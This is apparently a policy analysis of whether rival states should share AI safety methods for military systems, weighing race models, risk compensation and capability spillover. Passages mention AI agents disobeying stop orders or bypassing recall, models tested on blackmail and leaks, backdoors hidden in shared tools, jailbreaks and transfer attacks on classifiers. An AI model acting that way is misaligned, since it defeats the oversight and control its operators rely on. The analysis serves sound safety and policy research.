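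Cooperation might advance AI capabilities worldwide, because some safety methods also make systems perform better or easier to deploy. It might help the rival more than the state that shares, which matters most to whichever state is ahead. It might reveal secrets that aren't about AI. For instance, a joint study of how AI could attack computer networks might require each side to describe its own networks. It might also let a rival do harm by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

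The group then judged four areas of work against these risks. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Verification mechanisms are technical ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as that its developer trained it on a particular dataset. Evaluations measure what a system can do and how safely it behaves. Infrastructure is the software and computers that safety researchers use.

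| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

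Protocols rank highest because writing one mostly means organizing what both sides already know. Verification ranks nearly as high because it confirms a claim one side has already made and need not reveal anything new. The group compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew beforehand how much the other could see. But an inspector who visits a data centre to check its computing power may also see its security systems, and a rival that helped build a verification tool might hide a flaw in the tool and use it to cheat.

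Evaluations are harder to share. To find the most a model can do, a tester has to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some models. A good test also gives developers a score to aim for. Infrastructure gets the worst ratings because software and computers serve many purposes, although sharing them would make it easier to notice what a rival was using them for.

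The group concludes that verification and protocols suit cooperation best, but it also sees room for safer cooperation in each of the other two areas. Two states could use the same software for running tests without sharing their most sensitive tests. They could also compare ways of checking the monitors that watch an AI, which the group considers less risky than jointly evaluating the AI itself.

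These ratings are informed opinions, and the group did not measure any of the risks. It also did not assess the benefits, so a rating of "minimal" means that an exchange would probably do little harm, not that it would be worthwhile. The group did not rate methods for training a model to behave well, which are the alignment techniques most likely to change a rival's weapons. It mentions training on human preferences only as an example of a safety method that also improves performance.

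### Three shorter rules

Knight and Singer's proposals follow the rule that each country should share how it looks for dangers but withhold its testers' tactics and findings, including any chemical or biological knowledge that could make a model dangerous. Knight and Singer compare this to civil aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but meet the same safety standards.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) compares how much a method improves a model's safety with how much it improves its capability. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes that if a method made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He does not explain how anyone would measure the two percentages. If technical exchanges look too risky, he suggests the two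 sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

RAND is the most cautious. It thinks the United States might do better to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management and incident reporting, because safety methods can also make models more capable. Developers could use a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks to improve that skill, and research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND also favours discussing "red lines", the thresholds at which a system's behaviour should cause alarm, and lessons from running a safety institute.

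Another way to choose what to share is by the type of danger instead of the type of knowledge. Tsinghua CISS borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. CISS would begin with misuse. The air-defence accident falls under malfunctions, so it would probably be addressed later.

These rules come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Singer and two RAND researchers are among the Bucknall paper's 22 authors, and Singer and Sheehan are colleagues at Carnegie.

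### Applying the rules to three military items

None of these writers applied a rule to a particular weapon. Suppose the state that shot down the airliner could give its rival three things: a protocol for testing target recognition, a training method that makes a model follow orders more exactly, and a list of inputs that make its own radar program fail.

Under the test protocol, engineers might use recordings that the program was not trained on, change one feature of a radar track at a time, and count how often the label changes. Knight and Singer's rule would allow the state to share the protocol, since it describes how to look for a danger, but the state would withhold the changes that worked best. Under RAND's rule, the state would keep the technical steps secret and discuss only matters such as who must approve the results and when to repeat the test. It is unclear whether Sheehan's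 rule would allow sharing, because a test that exposes confusion about airliners may also help engineers detect more bombers. The ratings by Bucknall and colleagues are also inconclusive, because they depend on how the document is classified. The risk is minimal throughout if it counts as a protocol, but moderate if it counts as an evaluation, because its subject is sensitive.

The rules agree more about the training method. Knight and Singer rule out sharing anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, and RAND warns that training on human preferences can instil whatever values the trainer chooses. Sheehan's rule would usually exclude the method too, because a drone that follows orders more exactly is a better weapon. But it might allow a narrower method, such as one that only made a drone stop reliably when its operator told it to, because that could prevent a serious accident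 while adding little to the drone's power to attack. The other two rules would still exclude it, because they depend on the kind of knowledge being shared and not on how much good it would do.

Testers found the failures on the list, so Knight and Singer's rule would keep it secret. RAND's rule probably would too, since the list is technical. RAND favours talks on incident reporting, but its example concerns how to run a reporting system, and it does not discuss how much a report should tell a rival about an incident's cause. A report that explained the transponder's role would reveal one item on the list.

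Sheehan's rule, taken literally, would favour sharing the list, even though the list would show the rival's pilots how to get past the air defences. This is because sharing it would help the rival look for the same flaws in its own program and might add little to what that program could do. The rule counts what a method adds to a model, so it misses the damage from what the rival would learn about its opponent. A state using the rule for weapons would need to count that damage too.

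The list could also describe flaws in the rival's program. Sharing it would alert the rival to flaws that the state might want to exploit in a war, and would reveal how closely the state watches the rival's forces.

The sharpest disagreement is over the test protocol, which is also the item closest to what Bessent expects the two countries to exchange.

### From civilian models to weapons

Most of these writers had civilian frontier AI in mind, and some of their reasoning does not apply to weapons. Bucknall and colleagues give low ratings partly because rivals can avoid sensitive subjects. If testing a model's skill at cyberattacks would expose secrets, the two sides can test whether it produces false or biased content instead. They would have fewer such alternatives when testing a missile battery. The group also rates protocols favourably on the assumption that rivals will leave out detailed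 practices that touch on national security, which would exclude most of what a military engineer would want to know.

Findings about weapons may also stay valuable for longer. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1-0528 and look for its flaws, but a rival has no such access to a missile battery, so a list of the battery's flaws might stay secret and useful for years. The case for withholding findings is therefore stronger for weapons than for the models that Knight and Singer discuss.

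Agreeing beforehand on what each side may learn carries over well to military AI, since the Open Skies Treaty applied the same idea to military surveillance. A common definition of an AI incident also carries over well. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one as a basis for compatible reporting systems, and the think tank CNAS (2021) earlier proposed common standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI. A common definition would reveal little about how systems are engineered, and it would help settle which incidents the channel agreed in September is meant to handle.

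There is some disagreement about whether military AI is a good subject for talks. CNAS (2026) calls it the "most tractable issue" for Washington and Beijing because both want to avoid unintended escalation, while Sun sees more room for cooperation outside the military. They may have different kinds of talks in mind. A shared fear of escalation is a good reason to discuss principles and crises, but it does not make either military willing to discuss its software.

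Selective sharing also requires some idea of which dangers matter most. Sisson notes that no method exists for prioritizing the possible causes of a military AI crisis or the responses to one. A government can judge roughly how much an item would reveal to a rival, but it will find it harder to tell which of the items safe to share would prevent the most accidents.

### Two objections

People who favour wider sharing can object that an item may be safe to share only because it contains nothing new. Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols favourably for this reason. If two states write down only the tests that both already use, neither is likely to discover that its radar program relies on transponders. In the earlier comparison of (p − q) × H with C, careful selection lowers C, the harm from a stronger or bolder rival. But it may also leave q, the chance of an accident after the exchange,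 almost as high as p.

Sheehan thinks even a modest exchange can be useful. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume that it has abandoned safety to win the race, and may do the same. He argues that officials in a detailed discussion can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, though having done so does not guarantee that they will act on it.

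Knight and Singer cite a case from gene editing in which outside pressure and common standards seem to have made a difference. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed the birth of twins whose genes he had edited in secret. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to offspring, and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules now match those in Europe and North America, "at least on paper". But other countries would have less to respond to in military AI, because an army can hide a failed weapons test, whereas He Jiankui announced his experiment himself.

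Opponents of sharing have the opposite worry, that a small exchange will grow. A rival that receives a test protocol may ask what counts as a passing score. It may then ask for sample recordings to check that it is running the test correctly, and later for an engineer to explain an odd result. Each request looks reasonable after the last one, but together they would transfer the working tools and tacit knowledge that the state meant to keep. Bessent's phrase "best practices" does not limit how detailed the practices may become.

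*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, gives some reason to think that governments can prevent this. It finds that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when the meetings are regular and narrow in scope, and both sides see some value in taking part. It recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. That precedent is more reassuring for incident reports than for testing methods. Naval officers can usefully discuss how ships behaved in an encounter that both crews saw, but engineers discussing why a radar program failed would soon need to know how it worked.

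## Whether a rival's more reliable military AI lowers the risk of war

Help with safety makes a rival's weapons fail less often, but it may also lead the rival to use them more. Accidents become rarer only if the drop in the failure rate outweighs any increase in use.

### A simple model of accidents

The earlier comparison of (p − q) × H with C treated the yearly chance of an accident as one number. Splitting it into two shows how more frequent use can offset greater reliability:

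accident harm = N × f × H

N is the number of dangerous uses in a year, such as drone patrols near the other side's ships. The failure rate, f, is the chance that any one use ends in a serious accident. H is still the harm an accident would do.

Suppose the state shares a technique that cuts the rival's failure rate per patrol, f, by 60 percent, to 0.4 of its old value. If the rival flies as many patrols as before, accident harm also falls by 60 percent. If it flies twice as many, harm falls by only 20 percent, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it flies 2.5 times as many, harm is unchanged, and if it flies three times as many, harm rises by 20 percent.

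More generally, a technique that removes a fraction r of failures lowers accident harm unless use rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − r). Use would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit of removing 90 percent of failures, but only by a quarter to cancel the benefit of removing 20 percent. This partly supports RAND's worry about systems that become only slightly safer.

Greater reliability could make accidents rarer but each one more dangerous. When a rival's drones often go astray, its neighbours may believe it when it says that another one has done so. After ten years without a mistake, a stray drone looks more like an attack.

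A weapon also does harm when it works as its operators intend. Let W be the chance in a given year that the rival deliberately uses the weapon against the helping state, and D the damage it would then do:

total harm = (N × f × H) + (W × D)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival flies 100 patrols a year, one in 1,000 ends in an accident, and each accident causes 50 units of harm. Accidents then cause an average of 5 units of harm a year. A 2 percent annual chance of deliberate use, which would cause 200 units of harm, adds another 4. Now suppose the shared technique cuts the accident rate by 60 percent, but the rival flies 150 patrols a year instead of 100, and deliberate use of the improved weapon would cause 250 units of harm instead of 200.

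| | Accident harm | Harm from intended use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the help | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| After, if the chance of deliberate use stays at 2 percent | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| After, if the chance of deliberate use rises to 3 percent | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The help prevents 2 units of accident harm, so it reduces total harm only if harm from intended use rises by less than 2 units. In this example, intended use causes 4 units of harm a year, so a 50 percent rise would cancel the gain. If it caused 40 units, a 5 percent rise would be enough. A state that mainly fears an attack therefore has much less reason to help than one that mainly fears an accident. Some of the dispute about sharing may stem from disagreement about which danger is larger.

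### What makes a state take more risks

Researchers use formal models of technology races to try to explain why a rival would use a weapon more, which the calculation above does not explain. They work out what each state would do if it pursued its own interests and expected the other to do the same.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

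Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. The paper does not model safety help, but its formulas show what would happen if a shared technique halved the speed that each team gives up for its precautions. Since only the ranking of the teams matters, this is equivalent to doubling μ. For two bitter enemies (e = 1) who each know their own capability but not the other's, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 33 percent. In this model, reducing the speed lost to precautions never raises the risk.

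Information about capability can raise the chance of disaster. If the same two enemies, with μ at 2, also learn each other's capability, it rises from 33 to 42 percent, because a team with a close rival neglects safety to stay ahead. But for milder rivals (e = 0.5) with μ at 1, the same information lowers the chance from 56 to 42 percent. This matters for safety evidence because a table of error rates shows how capable a system is as well as how safe it is.

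Armstrong and colleagues assume that some team always builds the AI, and that no team can wait or settle for a weaker version. Stafford and colleagues allow both options, which is why they find that safety help can backfire. In one of their worked examples, enmity is fairly low, one state is ahead, and deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries some chance of disaster each time. If that chance is above about 20 percent, both states wait while one is ahead, and both deploy a weaker version if they draw level. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker version while the laggard waits, but both deploy their most powerful versions if they draw level. Below 17 percent, both always deploy their most powerful versions.

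Cutting the chance of disaster from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to stop being cautious, and the total risk would rise. Further improvements would lower the risk again, but from this higher level. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the riskier one.

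The exact percentages depend on the numbers Stafford and colleagues put into the example, and no real weapon has known thresholds of this kind. The model also assumes that each state knows how advanced the other is and that both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model of two competing firms, low risk keeps a race going indefinitely, while high risk rules it out.

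In the same model, a hostile state that is behind and has been cutting corners may become more careful once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports some supporting evidence from an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. If governments behave the same way, help that leaks some capability to a lagging enemy could make accidents less likely. It could also make the enemy more dangerous in a war, which these models do not count separately from losing the race.

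### Whether openness calms a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so a state with better technology is more likely to win but no longer certain to. They define decisiveness as how much a small lead improves a state's chances. In a highly decisive race, two states that learn they are close will cut corners to get slightly ahead. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains little, and openness mainly leads states that learn they are far behind to try less hard. In their simulation of two hostile states, openness made the race safer at low and moderate decisiveness and more dangerous only at high decisiveness.

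Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues show both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by sharing credible information about its capabilities. But when the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a slight lead by launching the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, it started the space race. Other explanations could also fit these cases, so they illustrate the model without testing it.

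For most military AI, the model supports openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to cut few corners when racing to build a new fighter jet or tank, even against bitter rivals, because losing would do them little harm. The same is probably true of a better radar classifier. But if an AI seemed likely to give one state a lasting advantage over every other military, evidence about how well it worked could make the race more dangerous.

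They also consider races in which both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster, as they could if both sides were flying drones. The risk is higher in these races because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager explore a possible remedy, a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous technology.

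How far a rival has progressed with military AI may matter as much as how hostile it is. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) studied whether the United States should keep trying to persuade a country acquiring nuclear weapons to give them up, attack it, or accept the weapons and help make them safe. They argued that denying such countries critical materials makes unsafe arsenals more likely, but they did not conclude that the United States should always help. The best choice depended on how strongly the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, on the other country's size, friendliness and tolerance for risk, and on whether that country had built or deployed the weapons.

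In the accident model, an offer of help before a rival deploys a weapon may persuade it to go ahead, which raises N from zero. Once the weapon is in service, that harm has already happened, but help can still lower f. Feaver and Niou add that a small enemy such as North Korea wants to convince the United States never to attack, while the United States wants to convince North Korea never to deploy. An early promise of safety help could weaken the American position.

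### How much people offset safety measures

These models show that risk compensation could cancel the benefit of safer technology, but not how large the effect is in practice. Much of the evidence comes from studies of road safety. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, concluded that American car safety rules had led drivers to take more risks. His work suggested that additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset the reduction in deaths among people inside them. A state that helps its rival is like the pedestrian, because it may suffer from risks the rival now feels safe enough to take.

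Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers did offset some of the benefit but that the engineering gains were much larger. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on seat belt use from across the United States. It found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. A 2023 replication, which FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* lists as successful, linked stricter belt laws to 5 to 9 percent fewer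 deaths among people in cars.

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* gives a more extreme example, quoting a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. The study found that mandatory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. That trade-off was excellent for drivers but would be worse between armed rivals, where even an accident that kills nobody can start a crisis.

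People may take more risks in response to a safety improvement if they can feel it. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) argues that better brakes alone do not make driving safer, because drivers soon learn how quickly they can stop and leave less room. Econlib notes that drivers with antilock brakes tended to follow other cars more closely. A commander would probably notice if his drones became easier to control. In the air-defence example, however, nobody knew that the program relied on transponders. Correcting that flaw would make the battery safer, but its commander would have no new reason to trust it unless someone told him how much it had improved.

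One experiment complicates this argument. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, although the helmet offered no protection in that task. Outside the laboratory, the effect seems small at most. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, describes research in which adjusting for possible risk compensation hardly changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

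Driver assistance is a closer comparison to military AI, because the human has to supervise a machine. NatCen, a British research organisation, found that drivers often overestimated these systems and that misplaced trust made them less attentive and slower to respond. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, cite preliminary crash data suggesting that drivers disengage more often when a car partly drives itself. The danger here comes from people supervising the machine less carefully, even if they use it no more than before.

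In the accident model, f depends on how often the machine makes mistakes and how often the human fails to catch them. Suppose the officer in the air-defence example used to miss 30 percent of the program's mistakes. If the program makes 60 percent fewer mistakes, but the officer comes to trust it and so misses 75 percent of them, accidents are as common as before.

Overall, the road studies suggest that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement. But they mostly cover people who were already driving, so they provide little evidence about whether a general would take a weapon out of storage once it had been fixed. Use could rise much more sharply in that case. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about systems that a rival already uses heavily than about those it has not yet deployed.

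### Which kind of reliability

A weapon can be reliable in several ways, which affect the danger differently. A drone that stops or returns when ordered can prevent a mistake from becoming a battle, which lowers both f and H. This ability adds little to the damage the drone could do in an attack. Leaders might still send such drones closer to the other side because they expect to be able to recall them, which resembles the American worry about coded locks for Pakistan. But being able to recall drones also helps leaders end a crisis they regret starting.

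A drone that hits its target more accurately mainly raises D. It may spare some bystanders, but it also makes a planned attack more likely to succeed, which could raise W. Accuracy is especially dangerous in systems that find an opponent's nuclear forces, because it puts the opponent under the pressure Qi describes to use those forces or lose them. Even a perfectly reliable system could therefore make war more likely.

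Better target recognition falls between these cases because it makes an air-defence battery less likely to shoot down an airliner by mistake but deadlier in war. Whether it lowers the total danger depends on how likely the rival was to shoot at civilians by mistake, compared with how likely it was to fight a war.

More reliable AI is perhaps most clearly beneficial in warning systems. Stafford and colleagues describe an AI adviser that wrongly concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. Correcting this error would lower W because the rival would be less likely to start a war out of fear. The benefit would be smaller if the same improvement also helped the rival find the other side's submarines.

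There is a stronger case for helping a rival stop and recall its AI systems and avoid false alarms than for helping it aim them. The case is also stronger for systems already in service than for those the rival distrusts too much to deploy. Even then, it depends on how the rival's military responds.

### What to watch for

A state could begin by studying its own forces. Suppose its navy gave half its drone squadrons a more reliable recall system a year before the others. It could compare how many patrols each group flew, how close they went to foreign ships, how often operators overruled the machine, and how many near misses occurred per patrol. If the new system cut failures per patrol by 60 percent and those squadrons flew 20 percent more patrols, accident harm would fall by about half, provided the average harm per accident stayed the same. Commanders in another country might behave differently,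 but this would still be better evidence than studies of drivers.

Observing the rival is harder, because radar and satellites can reveal some patrols, exercises and deployments but not how long an officer has to decide or how often a program fails. The observer would also need a comparison, since a military may fly more patrols simply because a dispute has worsened. The best comparison might be between systems, such as drones, that received a safety improvement and similar ones that did not. If the improved drones soon left storage, or their patrols increased well beyond those of the other drones, the help probably made the rival bolder. If both groups' patrols rose and fell with political tension, the fear of risk compensation would look exaggerated.

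These observations could settle much of the dispute about accidents. They would reveal less about deliberate war, because major powers fight each other too rarely for anyone to measure how a software improvement changes the likelihood of war. Changes in alert levels, or exercises that rehearse a surprise attack, would offer some clues, but a government would still have to judge whether its rival had become more willing to fight.

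## Whether alignment methods can be shared without capabilities

A safety method can also make a system more capable, a side effect called capability spillover. If sharing the method makes a rival's weapons work better, a deliberate attack with them would do more damage. The amount of spillover varies a good deal between methods. Researchers have measured it mainly in language models, so applying their results to a missile battery involves some guesswork.

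### Training on human preferences

Preference training is a well-documented alignment method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into the InstructGPT models. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

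The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When they compared GPT-3 with an InstructGPT model of the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

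A rival that learned this method would get a system more likely to do what its operators asked. It would also get much more use out of a small model, which matters for a drone that cannot carry a large computer. The training gave GPT-3 little new knowledge and lowered its scores on some public tests of reading and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of the original training material. But an army cares more about what its staff can do with a model than about its test scores, and by that standard the spillover into capabilities was large.

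### How closely safety follows capability

A rival might also gain some safety without help, by building more capable AI. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far this happens by comparing 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not had the later training that chat models receive, gave broadly similar results.

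| What the safety test measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people or an AI judge preferred | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Coping with older kinds of misleading text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
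| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they studied mostly tracked general capability. They worried that companies could use such tests for "safetywashing", or presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

The study compared finished models, so it does not show how much capability a developer gains by applying one safety method to one model. It does suggest that helping a rival's models resist jailbreaks and flatter users less would prevent more failures than helping them repeat fewer misconceptions, and would probably add less to their capabilities. Misconceptions will probably decline anyway as the rival's models improve, but improvement will not reliably fix the other two problems.

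Later studies also found that more capable models are often no safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested AI agents' tendency to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were better at simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40, so the trade-off may not be real. Models with similar knowledge also behaved differently depending on which company had made them, which suggests that developers' choices matter, though the study could not establish the cause.

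*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, covers more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic, scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the company's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

### Training on written principles

A developer can also write down the principles it wants a model to follow. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model can then replace the contractors in judging which of two answers is better.

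One principle for an AI that advises commanders on targets might be to say whenever the evidence that an aircraft is hostile is weak. A rival could read such principles and decide which to adopt. The method would also give the rival some capability, because it would need fewer people to rank answers and could train models faster. The method would work just as well with principles that favoured speed over caution.

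Safety training can also make a model less capable, an effect that researchers call the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies in which such training weakened models' reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop. If a shared method reduces capability, the rival's system becomes safer and slightly weaker, which suits the state that shared the method but gives the rival a reason not to use it. The rival's commanders would more readily accept a version without the tax, and it would leave them with a more capable system.

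*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, which adds artificial documents to the text that a model first learns from. This method improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capability and required no new algorithms. Two governments could share such documents fairly easily, though they would mainly help with language models and not with a radar classifier.

### Interpretability

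Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity as it processes different inputs, look for patterns that correspond to particular features, and then alter a pattern to see whether the output changes. In the air-defence example, engineers might have found that a silent transponder made the program more likely to label a track "hostile", even when everything else about the track suggested an airliner.

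A rival with these tools could find faults that neither side knew about. It could also use them to make its weapons more accurate, or to speed up a model by finding parts to remove. RAND warns that such research has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which is a reason for caution but does not show how common this is. Ren and colleagues left this field out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks, so there is no correlation to compare with the others.

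### Tests for dangerous behaviour

Some of these tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help to make a chemical weapon. RAND warned that developers could use cyberattack tests to improve a model's skill at cyberattacks, and the same concern applies to these tests. Ren and colleagues gave a model a worse safety score if it answered more questions about hazardous subjects correctly. A weapons laboratory could run the same test and treat more correct answers as a success.

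Other tests measure what a model tends to do. Testers might order an AI agent to stop, give it a chance to ignore the order, and count how often it disobeys. A rival that received such a test would learn when its own systems were likely to get out of control, and would gain little capability beyond a more obedient weapon.

A bad safety test could do harm even if sharing it leaked nothing. Wang and colleagues examined a test in which models label records of AI behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A military that relied on such a score might deploy a system that could not tell danger from normal operation.

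### Robustness testing

Engineers test robustness by altering a system's inputs and counting how often it fails. They can then train it on the cases it got wrong. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that how much robustness work also improves general capabilities may depend on the kind of test. Image classifiers' performance on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with their overall accuracy, but the correlation was −0.42 for images with tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier.

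Helping a rival's radar program handle unusual but genuine tracks would therefore be much the same as helping it recognise targets. Helping it resist deliberate tampering would also add a military capability, because a battery that resists decoys is harder to defeat. This help might look safer because the skill is separate from ordinary accuracy, but the capability scores in these studies do not measure the military advantage it gives.

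### Stop and recall functions

The simplest stop function works outside the AI. A drone might have a separate receiver that turns the drone around on a coded order, whatever the AI has decided. If an AI agent can change its own software, developers would also have to train it not to bypass the order and test that it doesn't.

A recall function itself adds little to a drone's power to attack. The main risk in sharing one would come from its radio link, because a link that survived jamming would also be useful in an attack. The sharing state could avoid this risk by explaining how the drone should respond to a recall order and leaving out the radio's design.

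It is harder to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact. Returning home is the cautious choice in peacetime, but in a war it would let an enemy send drones home by jamming them. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese project to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could keep supporting targeting decisions after losing communications. A rival might accept a recall function and then switch it off when war looked likely.

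### Working out the ratio

Sheehan's example of 25 percent more safety for 2 percent more capability implies a ratio of 12.5. A government could try to calculate the same ratio for InstructGPT. Its rate of invented information fell from 41 to 21 percent, a reduction of about 49 percent. It gave about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when users asked for respectful ones. Bias did not improve significantly.

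The government might measure capability by how often people prefer one model to another. People would choose each of two equally good models half the time, so a preference of 85 percent is a gain of 35 points.

| Safety measure | Safety gain | Ratio to a capability gain of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 49 | 1.4 |
| Toxic answers | 25 | 0.7 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |

All three ratios are far below Sheehan's. But if the government used the public tests of reading and translation instead, it would find that InstructGPT had become slightly less capable. By that measure there would be no spillover, so any real improvement in safety would justify sharing.

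The drop in invented information could also go on either side of the ratio. It is a safety gain if the fear is that a false report will start a war, and a capability gain if the rival uses the model to summarise intelligence. Even two measures of the same property can give different results. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 0.20. A government could make many methods look safe or unsafe to share by choosing its tests after seeing the results, so it would need to choose them beforehand.

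### Knowledge of how systems fail

A method that adds nothing to a rival's capability may still show the rival how to attack. For example, *Open-weight models*, a page from the American research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 report on software security. An AI model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks on six of the browser's releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

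Sharing a fix for a weapon could reveal the weakness it corrects. If a state shared a method for stopping radar programs from relying on transponders, its rival might guess that the state's own program had relied on them, and some of the state's air-defense batteries might still be running the old program months later.

The rival does not need access to the battery. The jailbreaks in Ren and colleagues' study were transfer attacks, developed on one model and then tried on others. A military could build a program similar to its enemy's, search for inputs that fooled it, and hope that some of them also worked on the real one. Robustness tools would speed up the search, and details of how the enemy trained its program would make the copy more accurate.

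A method's capability spillover is therefore a poor guide to this second danger. An enemy who knew enough about a weapon's recall function might be able to forge the recall order, even though the function adds little capability. Preference training can add a lot, but a general description of it reveals almost nothing about any particular weapon.

### What withholding can still achieve

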